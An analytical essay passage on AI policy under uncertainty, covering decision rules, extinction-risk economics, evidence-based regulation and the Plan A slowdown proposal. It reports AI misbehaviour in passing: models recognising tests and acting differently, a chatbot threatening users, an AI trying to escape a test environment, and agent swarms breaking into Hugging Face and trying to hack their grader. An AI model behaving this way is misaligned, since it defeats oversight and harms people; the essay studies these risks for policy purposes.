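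Winter and Bullock do not defend the first assumption. METR's measurements since April make it somewhat easier to believe, but Winter and Bullock define transformative AI by its effects on society, so slow diffusion could delay it beyond ten years even if models keep improving quickly. The evidence for the fourth assumption is stronger. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, and private employers can pay AI specialists many times what a government offers.

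Winter and Bullock also reject two arguments for writing strict rules now. The strictest version of the *precautionary principle* forbids an activity until its promoters prove it safe. Winter and Bullock argue that no revolutionary technology could meet that standard, and that a ban might do more harm than the technology. *Anticipatory governance* means predicting where a technology is heading and regulating in advance. They think governments are terrible at this, and cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to deal with home taping but which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

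### What a 5 per cent chance is worth

The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should devote almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to preparation. They write that a 5 per cent chance of some positive effect would justify a measure's cost "a thousand times over in expectation", even if the measure had a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing.

This is an expected-value argument. At a 5 per cent chance of success, the measure pays for itself only if the possible benefit is more than 20 times the cost. For the expected benefit to be a thousand times the cost, the possible benefit must be 20,000 times the cost. For a $1 billion programme, these thresholds are $20 billion and $20 trillion, the latter well over half of America's annual output.

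The break-even figure is easy to defend. Suppose a badly managed transition would cost the world $100 trillion, roughly a year of its output. The programme would break even if, in the one case in twenty where it worked, it cut the chance of that outcome by 0.02 percentage points. To return a thousand times its cost, it would have to cut the chance by 20 points, which is a lot to expect from $1 billion. Officials can approve the programme without believing in a thousandfold return, but they would need to believe in something like it to justify spending almost without limit, because the first billion would pay for the best available people and later billions would achieve less.

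The calculation also assumes that a failed measure does nothing. If a measure had a 5 per cent chance of doing good and an equal chance of doing equally large harm, its expected benefit would be zero. Winter and Bullock deal with this by restricting their claim to measures that are likely to do net good, and by telling governments to worry about harm to innovation but not about money. Political capital is also a concern, however, because a legislator can fight for only a few bills in a session, so each measure competes with others that might help more.

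Other scholars use similar arithmetic to justify banning AI. They argue that extinction is infinitely bad, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that a ban in democracies might not lower the risk, because authoritarian states would continue the research. Powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, they add, so its benefits could be unlimited too. Winter and Bullock themselves rely on small chances of enormous effects to justify spending but not restrictions, which is defensible because wasted money is a much smaller loss than a missed chance to prevent a catastrophe.

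### Preparing without restricting

Most of the measures they recommend gather information or bring expertise into government. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the idea, but the government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

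Whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of lawbreaking, but releasing a dangerous AI model may be legal. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a model like Mythos Preview without warning. They support a bipartisan bill that would protect employees who tell the government about substantial and specific dangers, even if no law has been broken.

They also want agencies rather than legislatures to define which models count as the most advanced. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold without a new bill.

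Keeping options open is also a reason to avoid removing existing rules too early. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposal that would have barred states, for up to ten years, from enforcing AI laws. Congress passes so little legislation that the restriction on states would probably have stayed in place with no federal rules to replace the state ones.

One objection is that officials with more capacity to regulate will use it too soon. Winter and Bullock answer that testers and reporting rules cannot shut down a company by themselves, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They take the danger of deliberate abuse more seriously, so they do not recommend wider emergency powers, even though an AI that had escaped control would require fast executive action. They also suggest limiting officials to AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders.

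Another objection is that inaction can close off options too. Winter and Bullock worry that rules are hard to undo once a government has committed to them, but no later government can withdraw a model that a company has published for anyone to download. A supporter of a temporary halt could argue that it preserves more choices because a government can lift it. Winter and Bullock would answer that governments rarely lift restrictions on schedule. The choice between preparing, licensing and halting therefore depends on which mistakes a government could still correct later, and the goal of keeping options open does not settle it by itself.

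### Four policies in three futures

Invented payoffs make it easier to see what the choice depends on. Suppose AI progress may stall, or AI may transform society with either mild or severe harm. A government can do nothing, build capacity as Winter and Bullock propose, require tests and a licence before release, or halt the most advanced development. A payoff of zero stands for life without transformative AI, and higher payoffs are better.

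| Policy | AI stalls | Transformative and mild | Transformative and severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | −200 | 200 |
| Build capacity | −1 | 99 | −50 | 50 |
| Test and license | −5 | 85 | 0 | 15 |
| Halt | −10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The last column gives each policy's worst regret, meaning its largest shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. If AI turns out mild, licensing yields 85 when doing nothing would have yielded 100, so its regret is 15. Halting has a regret of 100 in that future because it gives up all the benefits. A government that wanted to keep its worst regret as small as possible would choose licensing.

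This result depends on two numbers in the severe column. Building capacity is set at −50 on the assumption that a prepared government reacts in time to prevent three quarters of the harm. Licensing is set at 0 on the assumption that tests catch every dangerous model. If governments reacted faster and lost only 10, the maximum regret from building capacity would be 10, lower than for licensing. If governments reacted so late that they lost 180, and tests missed so many dangerous models that licensing lost 150, halting would have the smallest maximum regret, at 100.

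With the other payoffs unchanged, building capacity is better than licensing only if it prevents more than 92.5 per cent of the harm. Halting is the best option only if both alternatives prevent less than half of the harm. A government therefore has to judge how quickly it would react and how well its tests work, and it can study both without predicting catastrophe.

The evidence varies by danger. The UK's AI Security Institute can measure hacking ability cheaply and convincingly, so the table's optimistic assumption about tests is reasonable for hacking. Tests for loss of control are much weaker, because a model may recognise them and behave differently. The Commerce Department reacted quickly, shutting down Fable 5 within days of its launch, but its remedy was poorly targeted. An official could sensibly rely on licensing against hackers while having little confidence in it against a deceptive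 model.

### Guarding against the worst case

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Licensing is the best policy in the table under this rule too, because its worst payoff is −5, compared with −10 for halting, −50 for building capacity and −200 for doing nothing.

The law professor Tokson argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that this is the right rule when a new technology poses a nontrivial but unmeasurable risk of catastrophe. He is replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that the state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson objects that this principle would invalidate many existing laws. Governments have long acted on climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities.

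He also denies that estimates of extinction risk are baseless. A forecaster can separately estimate the chances that someone builds superhuman AI, that it pursues the wrong goals, and that it then wipes people out. Each step has relevant precedents, such as AI systems that have already misbehaved and species that died out after people or invasive animals arrived.

Splitting the estimate into separate chances helps show where forecasters disagree, but it does not make the total precise. If the three chances were 50, 40 and 25 per cent, their product would be 5 per cent. If each could be wrong by a factor of two, the product could be anywhere from 0.6 to 40 per cent. Surveys of experts do not narrow this range much. Tokson cites one in which a majority put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more, while others cite a survey with a median of 5 per cent.

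Maximin doesn't require such estimates, but it compares options only by their worst outcomes. Suppose licensing had a payoff of −11 in the stalled future instead of −5. Its worst payoff would then be one unit below that of halting, so a government applying maximin would halt. It would give up 85 units in the mild future to avoid losing one more unit in the stalled one. A government minimising regret would still choose licensing.

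The next table shows the choice under each rule. For expected value, it divides whatever probability remains equally between the stalled and mild futures.

| Rule | Original payoffs | Governments react quickly (capacity −10) | Both mostly fail (capacity −180, licensing −150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest regret | License | Build capacity | Halt |
| Best worst case | License | License | Halt |
| Expected value, 5% chance of severe harm | Build capacity | Build capacity | Build capacity, by a tiny margin |
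| Expected value, 20% chance | License | Build capacity | Build capacity |
| Expected value, 40% chance | License | Build capacity | Halt |

The regret rule needs no probabilities, but a government that follows it often acts as if disaster were quite likely. With the original payoffs, an official who maximised expected value would prefer licensing only if the chance of severe harm exceeded about 15 per cent. If both alternatives to halting mostly failed, the same official would halt only if the chance exceeded about 23 per cent. An official who minimised regret would choose licensing in the first case and halting in the second, whatever the chance. So someone who puts the chance of severe harm at 2 per cent has a good reason to reject the rule.

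The rule's result also depends on which futures a government considers. Without the severe column, the rule favors doing nothing, which has zero regret. Including the column means treating severe harm as a possibility worth planning for, which is itself a weak prediction.

The size of the harm matters too. If the severe future meant extinction and its payoff were −20,000 instead of −200, licensing would have to prevent more than 99.5 per cent of the harm to have less regret than halting. No testing system is that reliable. A government that uses regret to justify licensing therefore doesn't have to say how likely a catastrophe is, but it does have to say how bad one might be.

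Adding a policy that no one would choose can also change the result. When governments react quickly, building capacity beats licensing because its largest regret is 10, compared with 15 for licensing. Suppose a crash defence programme would lose 300 in the stalled and mild futures but gain 10 in the severe one. Adding it to the list raises the best payoff in the severe future to 10, which raises the largest regret from building capacity to 20. Licensing's largest regret is still 15, so it becomes the recommended policy. A lobbyist could exploit this by adding options to the list, so officials should check whether a recommendation stays the same when they remove the options no one would choose.

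### Putting a price on extinction

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting. In their model, a planner acting for humanity compares two worlds. In one, people remain in charge and consumption grows 1.75 per cent a year. In the other, AI takes over decisions and growth rises to between 5 and 40 per cent a year, but there is some chance that everyone dies immediately. The largest acceptable risk is 1 − W₀/Wₐ, where W₀ is total welfare in the first world and Wₐ is total welfare in the second if people survive.

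The answer depends mostly on how much people value becoming richer when they are already rich. Economists use *risk aversion* to measure how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If it equals 1, utility is *logarithmic* and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If it equals 2, no amount of wealth can raise welfare above a fixed ceiling. The table gives the results when the planner discounts future welfare by 1 per cent a year.

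| Annual growth with AI | Largest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Largest acceptable risk, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 4 in a million |
| 10% | 40% | 6 in a million |
| 20% | 59% | 7 in a million |
| 40% | 75% | 7 in a million |

Across all the growth and discount rates they tried, the acceptable risk ranged from about 5.5 to 91 per cent with logarithmic utility, and from about 1 to 13 in a million with risk aversion of 2. Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 9 per cent, with about 8 points of that due to AI. If the planner took 8 per cent as the risk, it would go ahead in all but one of the twenty cases with logarithmic utility, and in none with risk aversion of 2. Experts' estimates of p(doom) range from zero to nearly 100 per cent, but in this model one assumption about the value of wealth matters as much as most of that disagreement.

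The tiny numbers in the last column are very sensitive to the starting level of consumption. They imply that consumption starts at about 47,000 times the minimum needed to live, where welfare is already within 0.002 per cent of its ceiling, so almost any risk would outweigh the little that remains to gain. If consumption started at 50 times the minimum, the same equations with 20 to 40 per cent growth would give an acceptable risk of about 0.7 per cent, which is still low but roughly a thousand times higher.

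Discounting also produces strange results. With logarithmic utility and 20 per cent growth, the planner would accept certain human extinction after 104 years in exchange for the wealth in between, a trade few parents would make. With risk aversion of 2, the planner would require about 1,190 years before extinction.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety, and that a planner with realistic risk aversion would often prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. The conclusion about investment is much more robust. They find that even a planner with logarithmic utility, who tolerates large risks, would pay a great deal to reduce them. An official who doubts every number in the table can still accept that safety research is worth funding. The case against developing the technology requires a view on both risk aversion and p(doom), and Winter and Bullock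 hope to avoid taking one.

### Waiting for evidence

Many officials and researchers distrust such calculations and want to wait for evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he called for an approach based on empirical evidence and science. The investor Martin Casado argued against new rules until people understood AI's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wanted risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal policy".

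In the first payoff table, waiting means doing nothing until a warning comes and then acting. If every warning came in time, waiting would be the best policy, because it would cause no loss in the stalled and mild futures and would prevent the harm in the severe one. If a warning came too late, the government would suffer the full loss of 200, so the average regret from waiting would be less than licensing's 15 only if more than 92.5 per cent of warnings came in time.

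In his June essay, Amodei describes the difficulty as the *Collingridge dilemma*, in which a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He wrote that the transparency laws he had supported until then were insufficient, but were all that had seemed possible.

Casper and colleagues object that the evidence officials are waiting for is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers find it easier to measure whether a chatbot insults people than how it affects society over several years. Many of those researchers work for AI companies or receive funding from them. A good safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the disaster in 1986.

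Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research as a way of delaying regulation, and Casper and colleagues see a similar danger in AI. They point out that five of Bommasani's co-authors did not disclose their ties to companies that regulation might affect. A later note said only that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Undisclosed interests are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't refute it. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, because researchers had strong evidence of harm from smoking while the industry was denying it, and the evidence about extinction from AI is much thinner.

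More usefully, they distinguish two kinds of rules. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers may do with AI, and *process regulation* governs how they do it. In food policy, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Ignorance about risks can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, since the rule may forbid the wrong thing. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence.

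They list 15 such goals, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents, documenting shutdown procedures and protecting whistleblowers. As of February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them. The United States and the United Kingdom had each adopted one, the creation of a government institute that studies AI.

Documentation requirements matter because companies otherwise have a reason not to keep written records. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a design flaw could hurt them in court. If every developer had to document its risks, and courts could compare one company's records with another's, ignorance would no longer be a good defence.

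This distinction resolves much of the disagreement. Bommasani and colleagues demanded strong evidence for highly committal policy, and most of the 15 goals commit a government to very little. Their standard would also allow Winter and Bullock's reporting rules. The dispute remains for licensing, which is substantive because it can keep a product off the market. Strong evidence on hacking came in 2026, when models took over simulated company networks. Tests for loss of control are much weaker, and clear evidence of that risk may never come.

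Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* recommended limited rules while people found out whether stronger ones were needed. He added that they must look honestly enough to find evidence of safety as well as danger. That is a sensible condition for any reporting law, because a regulator whose budget depends on finding danger has an interest in finding it.

Waiting for certainty can also be a mistake when scientists have a good theory. Researchers predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, which prompted others to look for it. Governments later agreed to limit the chemicals responsible, an agreement that Winter and Bullock themselves count as a success.

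### How openly to speak of extinction

Advocates who can argue for preparation without mentioning extinction still have to decide whether to mention it. In his January essay, Amodei warns against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that disaster is inevitable and quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In his account, the backlash then polarised the subject and made it politically fashionable to ignore, although the danger was growing.

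He also disputes the argument that training will inevitably make AI seek power. He thinks it rests on a tidy theory with hidden assumptions, and that AI systems have repeatedly surprised people who reasoned from theory. He argues instead that AI models already develop strange behaviours their makers did not intend, and that some of these could prove persistent and destructive as models grow more capable. This argument does not require predicting which behaviour will cause harm, or being certain that any will.

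Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whose forecasts of AI progress proved too cautious, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but objects to the word "doomerism". He puts the chance of a takeover by AI with the wrong goals at around 40 per cent, and says the word lumps people with high estimates together with the sensationalists who share them. He thinks Amodei relies too much on the behaviour of today's models, which may be a poor guide to systems far more capable than people. He also wants Amodei to separate what a reasonable government should do from what current politics allows.

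Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was trying to sound like the sensible middle while discouraging anyone who spoke too plainly. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, made a similar complaint about the June essay. *AI #173* quotes him accusing Amodei of "softpedaling" by writing long passages on AI's benefits and on leadership by democracies but only one throwaway line on loss of control. Soares thinks mild, hedged essays keep the public calm when it should be alarmed. The June essay does say that future systems could threaten humanity, but it says little about how.

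Moderate language probably helps Amodei get a hearing from legislators who would dismiss talk of extinction, but it can also change which policy they favour. In the payoff tables, licensing minimises regret when the severe payoff is −200, but halting may do so when it is −20,000. A legislator who hears only about hacking and jobs will reasonably pick the milder number. Even an advocate who does not want to estimate the probability of extinction should therefore say that it is among the outcomes they have in mind.

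The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies* (June 2026), makes the opposite complaint, that AI companies talk about disaster too much. He calls this "doom trolling" and compares it to Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames but that it can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

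The dilemma leaves out a position that several companies say they hold, which is that disaster is possible but unlikely, and that stopping alone would leave the lead to someone less careful. Ford is a poor comparison here because a rival's uncontrolled AI could endanger everyone, while a rival's burning truck does not endanger Ford's customers. But every company can make the same excuse at the same time, so it cannot justify all of them. A company that sincerely holds this position should at least support rules that bind both its competitors and itself.

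Newport is right that a company can build useful AI products without frightening anyone. It is less clear that it can do so without danger, since the hacking ability that regulators measured in 2026 came from general-purpose models sold as helpful products. Amodei denies that AI has a public relations problem. He wrote in June that people worry because they correctly see that the risks are real, and that public concern about what companies disclose is democratic accountability working as it should. His company profits from being seen as the careful one, so it gives up less by being open than it might seem. Still, an industry that hid its fears would be more like the tobacco companies that Casper and colleagues describe.

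Others worry that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on how people assess extreme risks, discusses a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this worry in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom between February and June 2024. Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

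The extinction headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than extinction whichever headlines they had read. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm. In the second, ratings of how much immediate harms would matter fell by 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, but this result was of borderline significance and did not recur in the third.

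These results are good evidence that a reader can worry about both kinds of harm at once, but weaker evidence about politics. Participants read a handful of headlines and answered straight away. The experiments did not test how a legislature with limited time, or a regulator with a limited budget, would divide those resources between the two. Measures that gather information avoid most of this competition for time and money, because a law requiring developers to report incidents would cover both a biased hiring system and an AI system's attempt to escape a test environment.

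## Proposals to slow development

Reporting rules impose little burden even if AI turns out to be harmless. A slowdown would delay the technology's benefits whether or not AI is dangerous. Amodei wants one anyway, though he has experienced the harm of such delays himself. In his September essay, he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

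A rough calculation shows how much a slowdown must reduce extinction risk to offset the deaths caused by delaying AI's benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a one-year delay postponed the whole benefit by a year, the delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points would save as many lives on average.

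| Cut in the chance of extinction needed to break even | One-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| The whole medical benefit waits | 0.075 points | 0.75 points |
| Only a quarter waits, because people keep using existing AI | 0.02 points | 0.19 points |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could accept a ten-year delay to all of AI's benefits if it removed 7.5 per cent of that risk. At 1 per cent, the delay would have to remove 75 per cent of the risk, and at 0.5 per cent, even removing all of it would not justify the delay. The calculation includes only people alive today and leaves out every other benefit and harm. It also assumes that somebody would use the extra time well and that nobody less careful would develop transformative AI first.

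### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *Plan A* recommends the deal at its centre without predicting that governments will make it, and presents only the deal's consequences as forecasts. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes the deal as, at its most basic, an arms control deal.

In the story, American and Chinese leaders agree in 2029, a year before AI would have taken over AI research completely. They begin by finding the chips, a process Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Alexander wrote some of the plan's text, so he knows it well but is not neutral. Only a few firms design or make advanced AI chips, and nearly all of them are in the United States, China or places that depend on one of the two, so the governments could direct every new chip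 to a licensed buyer. They would look for existing chips using large data centres' electricity use and manufacturers' customer records. The AI Futures Project expects this to locate 98.5 per cent of them. All these chips would go to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors could monitor the other's work with equipment that would take engineers a year or two to finish.

Both governments would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, and companies would keep training and selling models below it. In the mid-2030s, progress would stop when AI systems reached about the level of the best human experts. Researchers would use these systems, confined to guarded data centres, to work out how to align stronger ones. Superintelligence would follow in 2040. Companies would also have to publish their AI research, so that dozens of firms could catch up with the leaders and outsiders could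 check regulators' decisions. To deter cheating, each government would be able to destroy the other's computing capacity, but would lose its own in doing so. The proposal's term for this is *mutually assured compute destruction*, after the nuclear doctrine.

Some advocates of a deal to slow AI development do not want to go as slowly as possible, because they expect the deal to weaken with time. For example, New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. A government that had hidden 1.5 per cent of its chips might build a dangerous AI with them, though the AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade. Training also takes less computing power every year, so a university's computers might eventually be enough to build one.

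A secret project would have few chips, but it could use any published algorithm. The plan therefore calls for public research and for less progress in training efficiency, because the discovery of an algorithm cannot be undone. A critic in the online discussion of the plan proposed going further by restricting the spread of advanced AI knowledge, as the US government has done with radar and nuclear weapons. The AI Futures Project replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if both governments secretly knew an efficient method, either could use it without the other finding out.

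### What the plan assumes

The plan's introduction and its authors' later explanations contain these premises:

| Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years | All the reasons for slowing down |
| No company has an adequate plan for controlling superintelligence | Catastrophe |
| The leading company will have a short lead and will not slow down alone | Catastrophe |
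| If a company does keep control, a tiny group will command the only superintelligent systems for some months | Power |
| AI at the level of top human experts will soon be able to take most white-collar jobs | Jobs |
| Governments, researchers and the public can learn much more in ten years than in a few months | Time to learn |
| Inspectors can find nearly all the chips and see what runs on them | Whether the deal would work |
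| China will want a deal because it is behind | Whether the deal would work |

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, before the plan's release, four problems that the plan's authors thought a slower timeline would ease: loss of control, too little time for policy, concentrated power and mass job loss. Only loss of control has to involve extinction. Much of their case depends on it, however, since they put the chance that misaligned AI literally wipes out humanity at 10 to 30 per cent, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026).

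Qubit also describes an informal test of the premise about short leads. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the project, asked an audience of about a hundred people how far ahead the first company to automate its research would be, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, which would leave one month for extra caution. A show of hands is weak evidence, but about 40 per cent of the audience worked at leading AI companies.

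The premise about jobs supports a slowdown much less than it seems to. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast on the plan, note that in the plan's scenario the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan would therefore postpone mass job loss by a few years. In the scenario, people are protected by a dividend for every citizen, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. If AI replaced workers but growth was disappointing, as in some of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, the government could not afford a dividend anywhere near that size.

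### Krier's objections and the replies

Séb Krier, who works for an AI company and used to work for the British government, published nine objections to Plan A. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes and answers each one, sometimes angrily. It begins with a list of "false representations", though one reader complained that some of these were simply disagreements.

Krier considers the plan a form of central planning, because officials would decide which research to allow and would cap the world's computing power and robots. He thinks this leaves too little room for trial and error. The authors reply that private companies would compete to solve alignment, that regulators would ban only the most dangerous training methods, and that several of the caps would use tradable permits. They add that a race would allow a few months of trial and error, while their plan would allow about ten years.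 This answers the objection about trial and error, but it is less convincing on central planning, because a limit on what every AI in the world may do is a very large central decision, even if many companies compete under it. In the discussion that followed, one author accepted that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects governments to handle it badly.

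His objection about state power is stronger. He argues that the worst abuses in history have mostly depended on the machinery of the state, and that the plan would give governments taps on data-centre networks and the means to shut down most training. The plan's checks are meant to catch a country breaking the deal, and would do little to stop a government abusing its own citizens. The reply is that an American president can already commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act or block its models with export controls, and that the taps would let the public and foreign governments see what American officials can see today. Events in 2026 support the first point, since the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act and the Commerce Department used export controls. But Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court because it knew what the government had done, whereas a business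 might never find out that officials were reading its AI traffic through a tap.

According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, by the blogger 1a3orn, the plan would let the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, serve consumers worldwide with a guarantee that nobody stores their requests. Another 100 million could operate with a partial guarantee, and 100 billion with none. Full privacy would therefore cover about a millionth of the computing power in a world where people used AI for nearly everything, and the plan has no mechanism to make governments respect even that. The AI Futures Project answered that the plan would still work with far more private use and without its ban on new open-weight models. Dropping both restrictions would make the plan considerably easier to defend.

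The authors correct some of Krier's economic claims. They do not propose nationalising AI companies, and they expect their policies to cut those companies' profits sharply. Krier mainly doubts the plan's growth rate, which reaches 50 per cent in 2032. He thinks the plan moves too quickly from AI that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal to use and able to replace almost all labour. The authors refer him to their longer arguments and suggest that he does not really believe in superintelligence. A reader objected that people can agree about how capable AI will be and still disagree about what it could accomplish in the world. Krier's doubt is reasonable, since growth in Korinek and Suh's model of a fully automated economy reached only 18 per cent a year unless machines also improved the technology.

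Krier also accuses the authors of imagining AI as a "Sand God", a single entity with drives of its own that is bound to turn on people. He prefers the researcher Eric Drexler's view that very capable AI need not take that form. The authors reply that their scenario contains many AIs with different goals, and that they expect fast but continuous progress. This answers the charge about a single entity but leaves open whether capable systems must have lasting goals at all, and the authors say their own written reasoning on AI goals is mostly out of date. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, many separate agents pursued a common aim that nobody had given them, which is some evidence for taking the danger seriously even without a Sand God.

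The two sides come closest to agreement on how compulsory publication would affect incentives. Krier says companies will invent less if they have to disclose their methods, and proponents of the requirement say that is the purpose. They also argue that users could check a model for a hidden agenda more effectively with its published training code than with the finished model. Another reader preferred access to the model, since researchers have more techniques for examining models than for auditing code. A co-author of the proposal then acknowledged that most of the training data would stay in a closed database, which people could not fully audit without AI.

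Krier also dislikes the scenario format. He says that a story fixes its assumptions in advance and that it mixes predictions with recommendations, a point he credits to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. The authors concede the mixing but think other formats are worse, because they let writers avoid making any claims about the future. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, adds that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth. Working out the details exposes contradictions, as the authors found while writing, but it cannot show that the premises are true. A detailed story is also less likely to come true than any one of its details.

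### Why Washington and Beijing might refuse

Krier finds the account of China's motives naive and asks what would happen to Taiwan. The authors reply that China is losing the race and will come to see that it needs a deal, but they do not answer the question about Taiwan.

1a3orn doubts that China will see itself as losing. He puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. The AI Futures Project accepted that its argument would be much weaker if China caught up or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, but added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. Even if each country could verify that the other was keeping a deal, they would still have to agree on one. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*,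 argues that China would be attracted by access to American algorithms and time for its firms to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make.

The deal also has no procedure for settling disputes. In the story, a Chinese company develops a promising method in 2031 for building AI that learns on the job, and American regulators think it is too dangerous. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a mutual ban. 1a3orn compares this with a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis. International agreements normally replace such bargaining with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system was meant to do, and a government would want to see the rules before it let a rival cripple its economy. The authors answered that they would welcome a better procedure, and that even a deal without one would be better than the present situation.

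Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, but no instrument can detect that a dangerous AI is about to emerge. Governments would depend on experts who often disagree, so each would worry that another might destroy the world's data centres by mistake or for some unrelated advantage. A country whose economy relied less on AI could end up better off than others by destroying data centres. Deterrence is therefore the weakest part of the plan. The chip inventory looks much more practical because it needs only customer records and inspections.

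### How company leaders came to support pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted the US government to help build the tools for a verifiable slowdown, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever signed the letter, and thezvi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. By mid-August it had 1,376 signatures, at least a quarter of them anonymous (Deseret News, 2026).

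Deseret News summarised the letter as a request to slow down. The passage it quotes says, more cautiously, that society may need the "option to buy time". Someone who expects AI to go well could agree with that for the reasons Winter and Bullock give for keeping options open.

Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for slower growth in capabilities now. He had changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, chiefly because it was helping to build its successors. The other reason was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers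 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His argument depends heavily on timing. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive, cheat or act coherently in the world. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Krier similarly says that pausing at GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have left researchers far worse off. Plan A takes the same view and would keep raising capabilities until they neared the limit of what people can control.

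Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, as banks do with some government supervisors.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needs government help, partly because rivals that agree to hold back products may break competition law. In the November sequel, Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His outline for legislation includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

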